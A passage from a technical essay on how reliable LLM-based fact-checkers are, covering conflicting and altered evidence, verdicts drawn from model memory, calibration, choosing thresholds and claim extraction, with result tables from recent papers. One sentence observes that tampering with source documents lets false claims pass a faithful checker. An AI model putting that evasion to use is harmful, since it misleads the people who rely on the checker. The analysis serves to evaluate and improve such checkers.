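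One remedy is to keep a record of which document replaced which, and when. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* uses such a record and counts a document as out of date if another had replaced it by the date in question. This works less well for laws, which often change through amendments to particular passages, so someone has to work out the current text. The paper cites a finding that language models got this text exactly right for only 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

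Liu and colleagues recommend a fixed version of the reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. A verdict relative to a dated snapshot stays correct even if the world changes. But the reader has to know the snapshot's date and decide whether the facts are likely to have changed since.

### Sources that disagree

Now suppose the notice gives the opening time as 9 and the website gives it as 8. Somebody has to choose a conflict policy before a checker can be right or wrong about "The clinic opens at 8". The claim is false if the notice takes precedence, but true if the newer source takes precedence and the website is newer.

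A checker without an explicit policy for conflicting sources still follows one in practice. Suppose one source says "opens at 8" and another says "opens at 9". A checker that passes any claim supported by at least one source will pass both, although at least one is false. A checker that flags any claim contradicted by at least one source will flag both. This second checker is faithful whichever source is right, but it also flags the correct opening time.

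A user's question can be one of the conflicting sources. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country from the film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The model answers "Freedstadt", which is false under their policy because documents take priority over the question. A different policy would make more sense in a storytelling game, where the user sets the scene. Liu and colleagues accept that such policies can be subjective and ask only that evaluators state them.

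Some datasets have a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence", so that annotators don't have to decide which evidence is right. Shah's data includes this verdict but groups it with "not enough evidence". Together, the two account for 9 of the 190 English claims and 81 of the 190 German ones. Anyone who turns these verdicts into flags still has to decide whether "conflicting evidence" should raise one.

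### Evidence that is wrong

Shah also altered the evidence by replacing details in the sentences closest to the claim. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the English claims fell from 80% to 22% at the milder of two settings, and to 17% at the more severe one. Deleting relevant sentences reduced accuracy much less.

These results don't necessarily show that the model misread the evidence. Once somebody has edited the evidence, a claim that contradicted the original article may agree with the new version. "Supported" is then the right verdict relative to E, even though the claim is still false in the world. An attacker can therefore get a false claim past a faithful checker by tampering with the documents rather than the checker.

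Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, ran a similar test with questions instead of claims. They used 600 items, half with a correct passage and half with a passage in which they had changed the answer. One question asks for the year of a census that counted 35 people in the Iranian village of Lukhi. The right answer is 2006, but an altered passage might give 1966 or, more blatantly, 2106. Each model also saw four worked examples. The table gives the share of answers that were true of the world:

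| Model | Correct passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.7% | 43.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.7% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.7% | 9.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.3% | 9.0% |

A model could get the second kind of item right only by ignoring the passage and remembering the answer. From memory alone, GPT-4o got 50% of those items right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48%, so despite the large drop, neither was far below the best it could have done. GPT-4o gave the true answer more often when the change was larger, in 23% of cases with the subtlest changes and 62% with the most blatant.

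A high score in the right-hand column is a bad sign for a checker that is supposed to judge claims against the passage, because a model overrides its context each time it gives the true answer. Llama 3.3 70B did this much less often than GPT-4o, which makes it worse at this test but perhaps a better candidate for checking claims against a company's own documents. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are several generations old by late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the conflict between giving the true answer and following the passage doesn't depend on a model's age.

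Instructions can shift a model from one goal towards the other. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B relied too heavily on supplied text, including mistaken Reddit posts. When the researchers told GPT-4o that the context might be wrong and had it weigh the text against its own knowledge, its overall accuracy across correct and incorrect contexts rose by up to 24 percentage points. That instruction is a conflict policy, and it could cause misses in a checker meant to be faithful to a document.

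### Verdicts from memory

A language model may use facts from its training even when its instructions limit it to the evidence. The verdict can be the same either way, as in the leap-year example, so an ordinary accuracy test can't detect this.

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a checker relies on the evidence it is given or on its memory. They gave the checker a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. In each of four further rounds, they deleted the sentences it had cited and asked again. A checker that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once that evidence is gone. If it keeps returning its original verdict, it must have either found other evidence or used its memory.

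These are the results on claims from FEVER, the Wikipedia-based dataset. The last two columns give the share of a checker's initial accuracy that remained:

| Checker | Initial accuracy | Left after one removal | Left after four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with standard fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
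| Llama 3.1 8B trained on removals | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The most accurate checker in the table also changed its verdicts least when its evidence was removed. Its training had included only claims with their evidence present, so it was never trained to withhold a verdict for lack of evidence. For the model in the last row, Deng and colleagues added a second copy of each training claim, with the evidence deleted and "not enough information" as the correct verdict. This nearly eliminated the problem on FEVER with almost no loss of accuracy. On a set of climate claims, however, this model scored 75%, against 84% for the one with standard fine-tuning. Part of the standard model's advantage may have come from memory rather than from the evidence.

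The figures after one removal probably overstate the use of memory. A Wikipedia article often gives the same fact more than once, so valid evidence may remain after the first removal. The right sentence also remains if the checker cites the wrong one. These explanations become weaker with each removal, and they hardly account for the 89% figure after four. Memory is also unusually useful on FEVER, and would help less with a clinic's private handbook, because language models have typically seen a lot of Wikipedia in training.

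For a strict checker, the harmful verdicts are those that stay "supported" after the evidence is gone, because they let unsupported claims through. The published figures combine these with verdicts that stay "refuted", which still raise a flag.

Newer models also go beyond their evidence. In the paired-passage test, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the 39 models were more prone to answer without sufficient evidence than to withhold an answer when the evidence was sufficient. Some of the unsupported answers were correct, which suggests that the models were drawing on memory. Qwen3.6-27B answered without sufficient evidence in 28% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 57% with it on, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily keep a model closer to the text.

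A model's memory is an extra source that nobody selected, and it has its own date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) dates Llama 2's knowledge to September 2022. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the model named Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. A checker that relied on this memory could pass the old name and flag the new one, even when given an up-to-date club website. For this reason, *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) never gives a model credit for sticking to its memory on claims about events after its training.

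### Naming the context

A checker can be faithful in one context and fail in another, even when only the language changes. With unaltered evidence, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% on Shah's English claims, 25% on the Greek ones and 18% on the Romanian ones. The claims differ between languages, so this comparison is rough. But when Shah machine-translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English, the scores rose to 64% and 51%. Good results in English would therefore not have justified taking a missing flag on a Romanian claim to mean that the claim was not false.

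The statement "this checker is faithful" is therefore incomplete. A complete statement for the clinic might be that the checker, when given the whole notice of 1 March, flags every English-language claim that contradicts it, and that the notice takes precedence over the website and the model's background knowledge. That statement can be tested, and it makes clear what a missing flag leaves open, such as whether the clinic has changed its hours since 1 March.

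## Confidence scores and where to set the threshold

In the clinic example, the checker gave "opens at 8" a falsity score of 0.96 and the parking claim 0.60. Checkers produce these scores in quite different ways, so a 0.60 from one checker may mean something very different from a 0.60 from another.

### Where a score comes from

A trained classifier computes one raw number for each verdict, then turns the numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula, which raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. If the raw numbers for the claim "The clinic opens at 8" are 1 for supported, 3 for contradicted and 0 for not enough information, the probabilities are about 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04. A lenient checker can use 0.84 as its falsity score, while a strict one would use 0.89, which is 1 minus the probability of "supported".

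A classifier's probabilities depend on how people labelled similar pairs of texts in its training data. They add up to 1 even when the text is unlike that data, so if a classifier trained on Wikipedia sentences is given a page of tax law, a high probability may be a poor guide to whether the verdict is correct. As a precaution, *Trust but Verify* (Rawte, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) changes any verdict with a probability below 0.6 to "not enough information".

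Raising the confidence cut-off can cause or prevent misses, depending on how the checker treats claims labelled "not enough information". Suppose the classifier labels "opens at 8" as contradicted, with a probability of 0.65. Raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the verdict to "not enough information". A lenient checker then passes the claim, which is a miss if the claim is false. A strict checker flags claims with that verdict, so the higher cut-off prevents misses by turning low-confidence "supported" verdicts into flags.

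A language model used as a judge provides a second kind of score. Before it writes each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Reasoning's Razor* supplies the judge's answer up to the verdict, then reads off the probabilities of "PASS" and "FAIL". If these are 0.12 and 0.78, the falsity score is 0.78 / (0.12 + 0.78), or about 0.87.

This number measures how strongly the model favours one word over the other, not the chance that the claim is false. Computing it requires access to the probabilities and a verdict in a fixed form. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it works badly for free-text answers, because the same verdict can be phrased in many ways.

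The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a percentage. *Reasoning's Razor* prompts the model for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. The confidence is that the verdict is correct, so "PASS, 92" corresponds to a falsity score of 0.08, not 0.92.

Stated percentages are also coarse. The researchers compared them with token probabilities on a related task, recognising unsafe text, using the reasoning model QwQ-32B with its reasoning turned off. They set each threshold so that at most 1% of the safe texts were flagged. Token probabilities then flagged 31% of the unsafe texts on average, and stated percentages flagged 10%. On five of the nine datasets, stated percentages flagged none. The two scores ranked the texts in much the same order, so rounding is probably the cause. If a model gives 95 to a tenth of the safe texts and never goes higher, any threshold will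 flag either at least a tenth of them or nothing.

The fourth method is to run the judge several times, with some randomness, and count the verdicts. If seven runs out of ten end in "false", the score is 0.7. The score measures how stable the verdict is, so it reveals when a model is more or less guessing, but a model that has learned a wrong fact may give the same wrong verdict all ten times. Ten runs also take ten times as much compute as one and allow only eleven different scores.

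Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, look for unstable answers without running the model repeatedly at checking time. During training, they make small random changes to a model's internal state just before it writes its answer, and record whether the answer changes. They use these records to train a small add-on, and a detector built on the add-on's output can then score new answers. They assume that wrong answers change more easily than right ones, so the method can't help with an error that the model has learned firmly.

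### Combining certainty with consistency

Each kind of score has different weaknesses, so combining them makes sense. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores, both computed before the model sees any evidence.

The first score, certainty, is the difference between the total probability of all the tokens that stand for "true" and the total for those that stand for "false". Totals of 0.7 and 0.2 give a certainty of 0.5. However, if the two most likely tokens stand for the same verdict, the method sets certainty to 1, which can greatly overstate it. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.30, "true" 0.28, "False" 0.27 and "false" 0.15. The totals differ by only 0.16, but certainty is set to 1 because the two most likely tokens are "True" and "true".

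The second number is consistency. The model explains the claim first assuming it is true, then assuming it is false. For "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model that has learned the right answer should mention Canberra both times. An entailment classifier scores how much the two sets of explanations contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average contradiction. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, which stays low if either one is low. For 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5.

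Wang and colleagues compared this score with stated confidence using expected calibration error. This measure groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the error with Gemini 2.5 Pro was 23.5 percentage points for stated confidence and 12.9 for the score. On HoVER, where a claim may require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the error with GPT-4o mini fell from 39.4 to 20.8. With an average gap of 21 points, the score is still a poor estimate of the probability that a verdict is correct.

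The checker uses the certainty and consistency scores to decide how much research a claim needs. If both are high, it gives a verdict from memory. If both are low, it runs a long search in several rounds. If only certainty is high, it searches for evidence on the points where the explanations disagree. If only consistency is high, the model first works out what information it lacks.

With GPT-4o on HoVER, this checker had an F1 score of 0.76 on false claims, against 0.68 for the best of four rivals. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of false claims that get flagged. The gains were mostly smaller in the other tests, and with the small model Mistral 7B on SciFact, the checker scored 0.53, against 0.57 for the one rival tested. A higher F1 score doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed false claims, because F1 can also rise when false alarms fall.

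The first branch is the worrying one for anyone who relies on missing flags, because a model that had wrongly but firmly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia could be both certain and consistent. The checker would then pass the claim without looking anything up.

### Confident models and accurate ones

Qazi and colleagues measured confidence more crudely, by counting how often a model gives a definite verdict. They took 5,000 claims in 47 languages that 174 fact-checking organisations had rated plainly true or false, and gave them to nine models without any evidence. Three of the four prompts imitated ordinary users, with questions such as "Is this true?" in the language of the claim. The fourth was an instruction to act as a professional fact-checker and answer in a fixed format. Two annotators sorted the replies to the user-style prompts into true, false and "other", which included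 any reply hedged with a word like "probably".

The smallest model, Llama 2 7B, gave definite verdicts on up to 88% of the claims, but only about 60% of those verdicts were right. GPT-4o was right in up to 89% of its definite verdicts, but it sometimes gave one on fewer than 40% of the claims. The reasoning model o1-preview gave definite verdicts on 72% of the claims, and 84% of those were right, although it was tested only with the fact-checker prompt.

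The difference is clearer on the Portuguese claims. Out of 100, Llama 2 7B would get about 30 wrong and leave 18 undecided, while GPT-4 would get about 5 wrong and leave 73 undecided.

Qazi and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overrate themselves. That may read too much into the result. The fact-checker prompt made the smaller models give definite verdicts much more often, so the measure partly reflects how a model responds to instructions. All nine models are also old. But what a filter does with undecided claims matters for newer models too. If it passes them, every false claim among the 73 that GPT-4 left undecided gets through, and the more careful model may well have the higher miss rate.

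### Why good calibration isn't enough

Suppose somebody fixes all the calibration problems. Take a perfectly calibrated checker, so that exactly 30% of the claims it scores at 0.3 are false, and likewise for its other scores. It checks 1,000 claims:

| Falsity score | Claims | False | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
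| **All** | **1,000** | **245** | **755** |

With τ at 0.5, the checker flags the bottom two groups. It misses 30 + 60 = 90 false claims, or 37% of them, and raises 45 false alarms. With τ at 0.2, it misses only 30 (12%) but raises 185 false alarms. (The number of flags is a poor guide to the number of false claims, too. It is 200 at one threshold and 400 at the other, and the right answer is 245.)

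There is a general rule behind this. If the checker is calibrated, a claim with score s is false with probability s, and the checker misses it exactly when it is false and s is below τ. Adding up over all the claims gives

> expected number of misses = the sum of all scores below τ.

Similarly, the expected number of false alarms is the sum of 1 − s over all claims that score τ or more. The miss rate is the expected number of misses divided by the sum of all the scores, here 90 / 245.

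The expected number of misses is therefore zero only if every unflagged claim has a score of exactly 0. If a calibrated checker leaves a claim with a score of 0.01 unflagged, there is a 1% chance that it has missed a false claim. So a calibrated checker can be faithful only if it flags every claim with a score above 0.

Calibration limits the share of unflagged claims that are false. Every unflagged claim has a score below τ, so on average that share must also be below τ. At τ = 0.2, 30 of the 600 unflagged claims are false, or 5%, even though the miss rate is 12%.

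Greater separation between the scores of false and true claims reduces misses. A checker that gave all 1,000 claims a score of 0.245 would be perfectly calibrated on this set but have no separation. At τ = 0.5 it would miss all 245 false claims.

Recalibrating a checker often doesn't change how well its scores separate true claims from false ones. Platt scaling, a common method, fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into better probabilities. The curve normally keeps the claims in the same order, so any threshold on the new scores flags the same claims as some threshold on the old ones. The operator therefore has the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

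### The trade-off curve

Moving the threshold from 1 down to 0 traces out all the combinations of errors that a checker can offer. These are the main stops for the checker in the example:

| Threshold | Miss rate β | False-alarm rate α | False share of unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 61% | 0.7% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 6% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 100% | no unflagged claims |

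Researchers usually plot recall, the share of false claims caught (1 − β), against α to get an ROC curve. A better checker's curve climbs faster. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The example checker has a fairly high AUROC, 0.88, but it reaches a miss rate of zero only by flagging every claim. AUROC averages over the whole curve, whereas a faithful oracle depends on the end where the miss rate reaches zero. A few false claims with very low scores barely affect the average, but they rule out every useful threshold.

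AUROC also doesn't measure how well the threshold was chosen. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, one version of the detector from Zhang and colleagues had an AUROC of 87% but labelled only 66% of the answers correctly. Another version had an AUROC of 84% but labelled 78% correctly. The first version probably ranked the answers better but used a worse threshold.

### Choosing by cost, by false alarms or by misses

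One way to choose a threshold is to put a price on each mistake. Let a miss cost M and a false alarm cost F. If a calibrated checker gives a claim the score s, passing the claim has an expected cost of sM and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − s)F. Flagging is the cheaper option when

> s > F / (F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold τ is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the best threshold is 0.1. Counting each miss as nine false alarms, the total for the 1,000 claims is then 455, compared with 855 at τ = 0.5 and 755 if every claim is flagged. If a miss is twenty times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.048. Every score in the example is higher than that, so it is best to flag every claim and do without the checker.

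This formula requires calibrated scores. With uncalibrated ones, the operator can try out different thresholds on labelled claims and pick the cheapest.

Costs are often hard to estimate, so many operators set a limit on one of the error rates instead. A company whose reviewers can tolerate false alarms on 10% of true claims would choose τ = 0.5 from the table and would miss 37% of false claims. A hospital that wants to miss at most 15% of false claims would choose τ = 0.2 and would need enough staff to handle the false alarms.

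The faithful-oracle assumption requires a miss rate fixed at zero. In the formula, this means giving a miss infinite weight, which pushes the threshold down to 0. Many deployed checkers instead put limiting false alarms first. *Reasoning's Razor*, for example, argues that practical systems often need false-alarm rates below 1%, because each false alarm blocks a legitimate request or makes the system redo a good answer. A threshold chosen to limit false alarms gives a reader no grounds for trusting a missing flag.

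*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for banks and other regulated firms. First, the people who will bear the risk decide how many errors of each type they can tolerate. The firm then collects labelled examples, uses some of them to choose a threshold and tests it on the rest.

Their paper and *Reasoning's Razor* use "positive" in opposite senses. Their paper scores how faithful an answer is, so a "positive" is an answer that passes, and a "false positive" is an unfaithful answer that gets through. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a "positive" is a hallucination and a "false positive" is a false alarm. Capping the false-positive rate at 5% therefore limits misses in the first paper and false alarms in the second.

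The simplest method that Sarmah and colleagues list doesn't suit a checker. It sets the threshold by adding a margin based on the normal distribution to the average score, or subtracting one from it. They warn that faithfulness scores tend to pile up near 0 and 1 and so aren't normally distributed. The formula also divides the margin by the square root of the sample size. That is right for estimating an average, but here it moves the threshold towards the average score as the firm collects more data, whatever level of risk the firm chose.

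A more direct method is to sort the labelled examples by score and read off the miss rate at each possible threshold. To aim for a miss rate of zero, the firm would set τ at the lowest score of any false claim in its sample, but a new false claim may score lower still and be missed. Conformal prediction, which Sarmah and colleagues also describe, can put a statistical limit on how often this happens, if new claims resemble the sample.

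### When the score is slightly off

Zhang and colleagues prove a result about thresholds that applies well beyond their own method. Suppose an ideal score exists, with a best threshold, and a checker has only an approximation to it. The approximation adds at most

> B × (the average error in the score)

to the share of wrong verdicts. B measures how crowded the area around the threshold is: for any distance ε, at most a share Bε of the cases may lie within ε of the threshold. If scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, then B is 2 for a threshold of 0.5. An average error of 0.03 in the score then adds at most 6 percentage points of wrong verdicts, or 60 claims in 1,000. With fewer claims near the threshold, B is smaller and so is the damage.

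As stated, though, the bound is wrong. The proof works only if the score's errors are unrelated to how close a claim lies to the threshold. For example, scores might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.5, and the approximation might mirror every score between 0.4 and 0.6, turning 0.45 into 0.55. The average error is only 0.02, so the bound allows 4% extra mistakes, but the 20% of claims in that range all cross the threshold. A safer version uses the largest error instead of the average. If no score is off by more than ε, only claims within ε of the threshold can cross it.

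Scores that cluster on a few values violate the crowding condition altogether. In the 1,000-claim example, 200 claims score exactly 0.3. If the operator sets τ at 0.3, a software update that lowers every score by 0.001 would remove all 200 flags and let 60 more false claims through. Stated percentages and counts from repeated runs cluster in this way, so it is safer to put the threshold between two common values than on one.

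### Reasoning before the verdict

*Reasoning's Razor* tested whether a judge does better when it reasons through the evidence before giving a verdict. It used ten models and HaluBench, a collection of six datasets in which each item has a question, a passage and an answer that may or may not be faithful to the passage. Each model judged the answers once with written reasoning and once without.

Reasoning raised the average accuracy of nine of the ten models. But when the researchers set the thresholds to allow at most 1% false alarms, all ten caught fewer hallucinations with reasoning than without. These are the average miss rates for QwQ-32B:

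| False alarms allowed | Missed with reasoning | Missed without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 48% |
| 3% | 38% | 38% |
| 5% | 31% | 34% |
| 15% | 15% | 23% |

The researchers trace this to extreme scores. In one case from their safety data, a model's probability that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. When many false alarms score close to 1, the threshold has to be even higher to exclude them, which also excludes many correctly flagged answers. Without reasoning, false alarms tend to have more moderate scores, so a high threshold can screen them out.

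The paper presents this as bad news for strict deployments, by which it means those that allow few false alarms. A reader who relies on missing flags needs few misses, so the bottom of the table is more relevant. With 15% false alarms allowed, reasoning reduced misses for eight of the ten models, which is evidence for using it in a filter that must rarely let a falsehood through. Even at that setting, QwQ-32B missed about one hallucination in seven.

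An operator can also average the scores from the two modes. For QwQ-32B, the average generally matched or beat the better mode in accuracy and recall. On questions about Covid-19, with false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 79% of the hallucinations with the average, 71% with reasoning alone and 27% without reasoning. Running the judge twice takes more compute, though. The ten models are also small or old by late-2026 standards, so the point at which reasoning starts to help may be different for newer ones.

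### Using a threshold on new text

Operators typically tune a threshold on one set of claims and then use it on others. *Reasoning's Razor* contains a simple test of how well that works, because it reports what QwQ-32B did on each dataset with reasoning and the same cut-off of 0.5:

| Dataset | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 5% | 28% |
| CovidQA (Covid-19) | 8% | 2% |
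| DROP (reading passages, often with arithmetic) | 8% | 31% |
| FinanceBench (company filings) | 9% | 12% |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved documents) | 19% | 23% |
| HaluEval (general questions) | 22% | 6% |

A company that tested this checker on biomedical text would expect it to miss one hallucination in twenty, but with the same model, instructions and threshold, it would miss more than one in five on general questions.

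*HalluScan* (2026) chose the threshold with the best F1 in one subject area at a time and applied it to the others. Thresholds from areas full of hallucinations had an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on similar areas, but only 0.06 on commonsense questions. In the scientific area 93% of the answers were hallucinations, compared with 2.5% in the commonsense area. A checker that flagged every answer would miss no hallucinations in either area, yet its F1 would be 0.96 in the first and 0.05 in the second. The low figure is therefore mostly due to false alarms, and *HalluScan* attributes the pattern mainly to how common hallucinations are. The dangerous case is applying thresholds from the commonsense area to other areas, where they led to few flags and an F1 of around 0.4, probably because many hallucinations went unflagged.

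A change in the base rate also spoils calibration. Suppose that in the 1,000-claim example false claims become four times as common relative to true ones, while the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. Of the claims scored 0.3, 63% are now false instead of 30%. The miss rate at τ = 0.5 is still 37%, but the false share of the unflagged claims rises from 11% to 34%. A threshold chosen by weighing the harm of a miss against that of a false alarm would have to change, while one chosen to give a certain miss rate could stay the same. In practice, new text usually changes the distribution of scores within each group as well, as the table above suggests.

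Recalibration may help a threshold carry over from one dataset to another. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) scores whether a system has enough evidence to answer a question, which is a different task from checking claims. Across six datasets, the median raw score varied by 0.35. The researchers fitted a correction on one dataset and applied it unchanged to all six, which reduced the variation to 0.05. This makes a fixed threshold less arbitrary, but similar medians don't guarantee similar miss rates, because misses depend on the lowest-scoring false claims, not the typical case.

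Changing the checker can upset a threshold as much as changing the text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) applied thresholds tuned for one scoring method to another on the same data, and warns that they may not be useful there because the methods spread their scores differently. A company that replaces the language model behind its checker should expect the same problem and choose its threshold again on labelled claims, even if the new model is more accurate.

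## Splitting a text into claims and putting the verdicts together

People usually read answers and summaries rather than single claims, and they want to know whether they can believe the whole text. A faithful oracle can't determine that alone. The extraction step also has to turn any falsehood in the text into at least one false claim, and the verdicts on the separate claims have to combine into a verdict on the whole text.

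Suppose the clinic's notice also has the line "Blood tests from 10", and the assistant writes, "The clinic opens at 9 on Tuesday, so you can have your blood test then." If the extractor returns only "The clinic opens at 9 on Tuesday", the oracle correctly passes it. But the oracle never checks the false claim about the blood test, so the patient still arrives an hour early.

### What extraction has to preserve

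Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose three criteria for a good set of claims:

- Entailment: if the text is true, every extracted claim must be true.
- Coverage: the claims should capture the checkable information in the text and leave out the rest.
- Decontextualization: each claim should carry enough context that adding more wouldn't change the verdict.

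Entailment mostly protects against false alarms. If every claim follows from the text, a false claim means that something in the text is false. A reader who relies on missing flags needs the reverse, that a false text always yields at least one false claim. This depends on coverage and context. In the blood-test example, every claim follows from the text, so the entailment criterion is met.

To measure coverage, they break each sentence into separate pieces of information. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two checkable pieces, and an extractor that returns "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" captures neither. To measure lost context, they write a fuller version of each claim, search for evidence on both versions and compare the verdicts. One of their example sentences describes a man called Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies. An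 extractor might shorten this to "Miller has been described as an architect", and a search could find support on a page about somebody who designs buildings.

They ran four extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for all of them. The last column has ranges because they tried two search engines:

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Short claim supported, fuller version not |
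|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 6.5–7.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 7.1–7.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 7.0–7.4% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 7.4–8.2% |

VeriScore has the best entailment figure but by far the worst coverage. Even a perfect checker would not receive 44% of the checkable details if VeriScore extracted the claims. The last column shows that in roughly one case in fourteen, a strict checker would pass the short claim and flag the fuller one. The small differences between Claimify and the other methods call for some caution, because Metropolitansky and Larson built Claimify and GPT-4o did most of the grading. The gap in coverage is too large for these factors to explain.

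Claimify also deliberately drops a whole sentence, including any clear parts, when it can't determine which of two readings the writer meant. It dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the language model. This sensibly avoids guessing, but in an interface that displays only flags, a dropped sentence would look the same as one that passed.

An extractor that looks for a fixed list of claim types similarly misses claims of any other type. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, which tests explanations of Formula 1 race strategy, describes an answer that named a driver's teammate and mentioned a championship fight, neither of which was in the supplied data. The extractor had no category for such statements, so the answer got a perfect score.

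### Lost conditions and unresolved pronouns

Extractors can drop a condition that a claim depends on. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about what would happen to the price of gold if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. The extractor SAFE returned "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more", without the condition. Four annotators judged 12.7% of 451 claims extracted by SAFE to be incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition, and 38% contained an ambiguous term. SAFE extracted an average of 24.5 claims per answer and missed an average of 1.24 links of time or cause.

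Dropping a condition when splitting a text can cause a false alarm, as when "opens at 8 for staff" becomes "opens at 8". It can also hide an error. "The price of gold could halve if jewellery demand fell by 1%" is probably false, but "the price of gold could halve" is vague enough to pass.

Pronouns are a problem for checkers that skip the rewriting step and read one sentence at a time. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Its body is made of titanium", from a text comparing two phones. The product sheet lists one phone with a titanium body and one with an aluminium body. A checker that sees only this sentence may pass it even when "its" refers to the aluminium phone, because the sheet also lists a titanium one.

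Their checker reads all the preceding sentences along with the one it is judging. The researchers tested it on summaries of city council meetings, using sentences chosen because they depend on earlier ones. It scored 92.2% on macro F1, an average of the F1 scores for the different verdicts. A version trained and run without the preceding sentences scored 88.6%.

Rival checkers did much worse than ContextCheck, but pronouns don't seem to be the main reason. On summaries of broadcast interviews, MiniCheck-7B scored 82% both on the original sentences and after GPT-5 rewrote them to stand alone. ContextCheck's advantage may come more from its training data, which a panel of language models labelled in much the same way as these test sets. The test sets include only sentences on which the whole panel agreed, so they are probably easier than ordinary text.

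### Checking the pieces against the whole claim

Some systems split even a single claim into parts. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) study a scheme that divides each claim into up to six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) and looks for evidence on each separately.

A fact-checker might check the claim "Dr Okafor gives vaccinations on Mondays" against the clinic's website. One page lists Dr Okafor among the doctors, another mentions vaccinations, and a third gives Monday's opening hours. Each part of the claim has some support, but no single page supports the whole claim. Dey and Collomosse call this patchwork aggregation.

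Their remedy is to take the passages found for the slots and score them again against the full claim, then revise the verdict to match. The table shows the accuracy of two small models on FEVER, the Wikipedia claims, and SciFact, the scientific ones:

| Method | Gemma2-9B, FEVER | Gemma2-9B, SciFact | Qwen3-4B, FEVER | Qwen3-4B, SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 88.7% | 76.1% | 88.2% | 69.7% |
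| Six slots | 61.1% | 68.6% | 64.6% | 71.3% |
| Six slots, then re-scoring | 78.7% | 77.7% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Split into simple claims | 93.3% | 73.9% | 87.2% | 72.3% |

Across three models and four datasets, the slots reduced accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations, by up to 27.6 percentage points. Re-scoring recovered 53% of the total loss. The last row of the table suggests that the rigid slots caused the loss. When the researchers instead split each claim into as many simple statements as it needed, accuracy on these two datasets stayed within five points of the whole-claim method's and was sometimes higher.

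Accuracy counts misses and false alarms together, so it is a poor measure of how far a missing flag can be trusted. Dey and Collomosse also report how often the passage given with a "supported" verdict really supports the claim, as judged by an entailment classifier. For Gemma2-9B on FEVER, this share was 50% with the whole claim and 59% with slots and re-scoring. The true shares are probably higher, because the classifier recognised only 79% of the cases that human labellers judged genuine. Still, slots and re-scoring gave better evidence for the verdicts on which an unflagged claim depends, despite having lower accuracy.

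### How misses add up

Now suppose that extraction is perfect. A text has 30 claims, the base rate π is 10% and the miss rate β is 20%. Each claim has a 2% chance of being false and getting through. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one false claim gets through is

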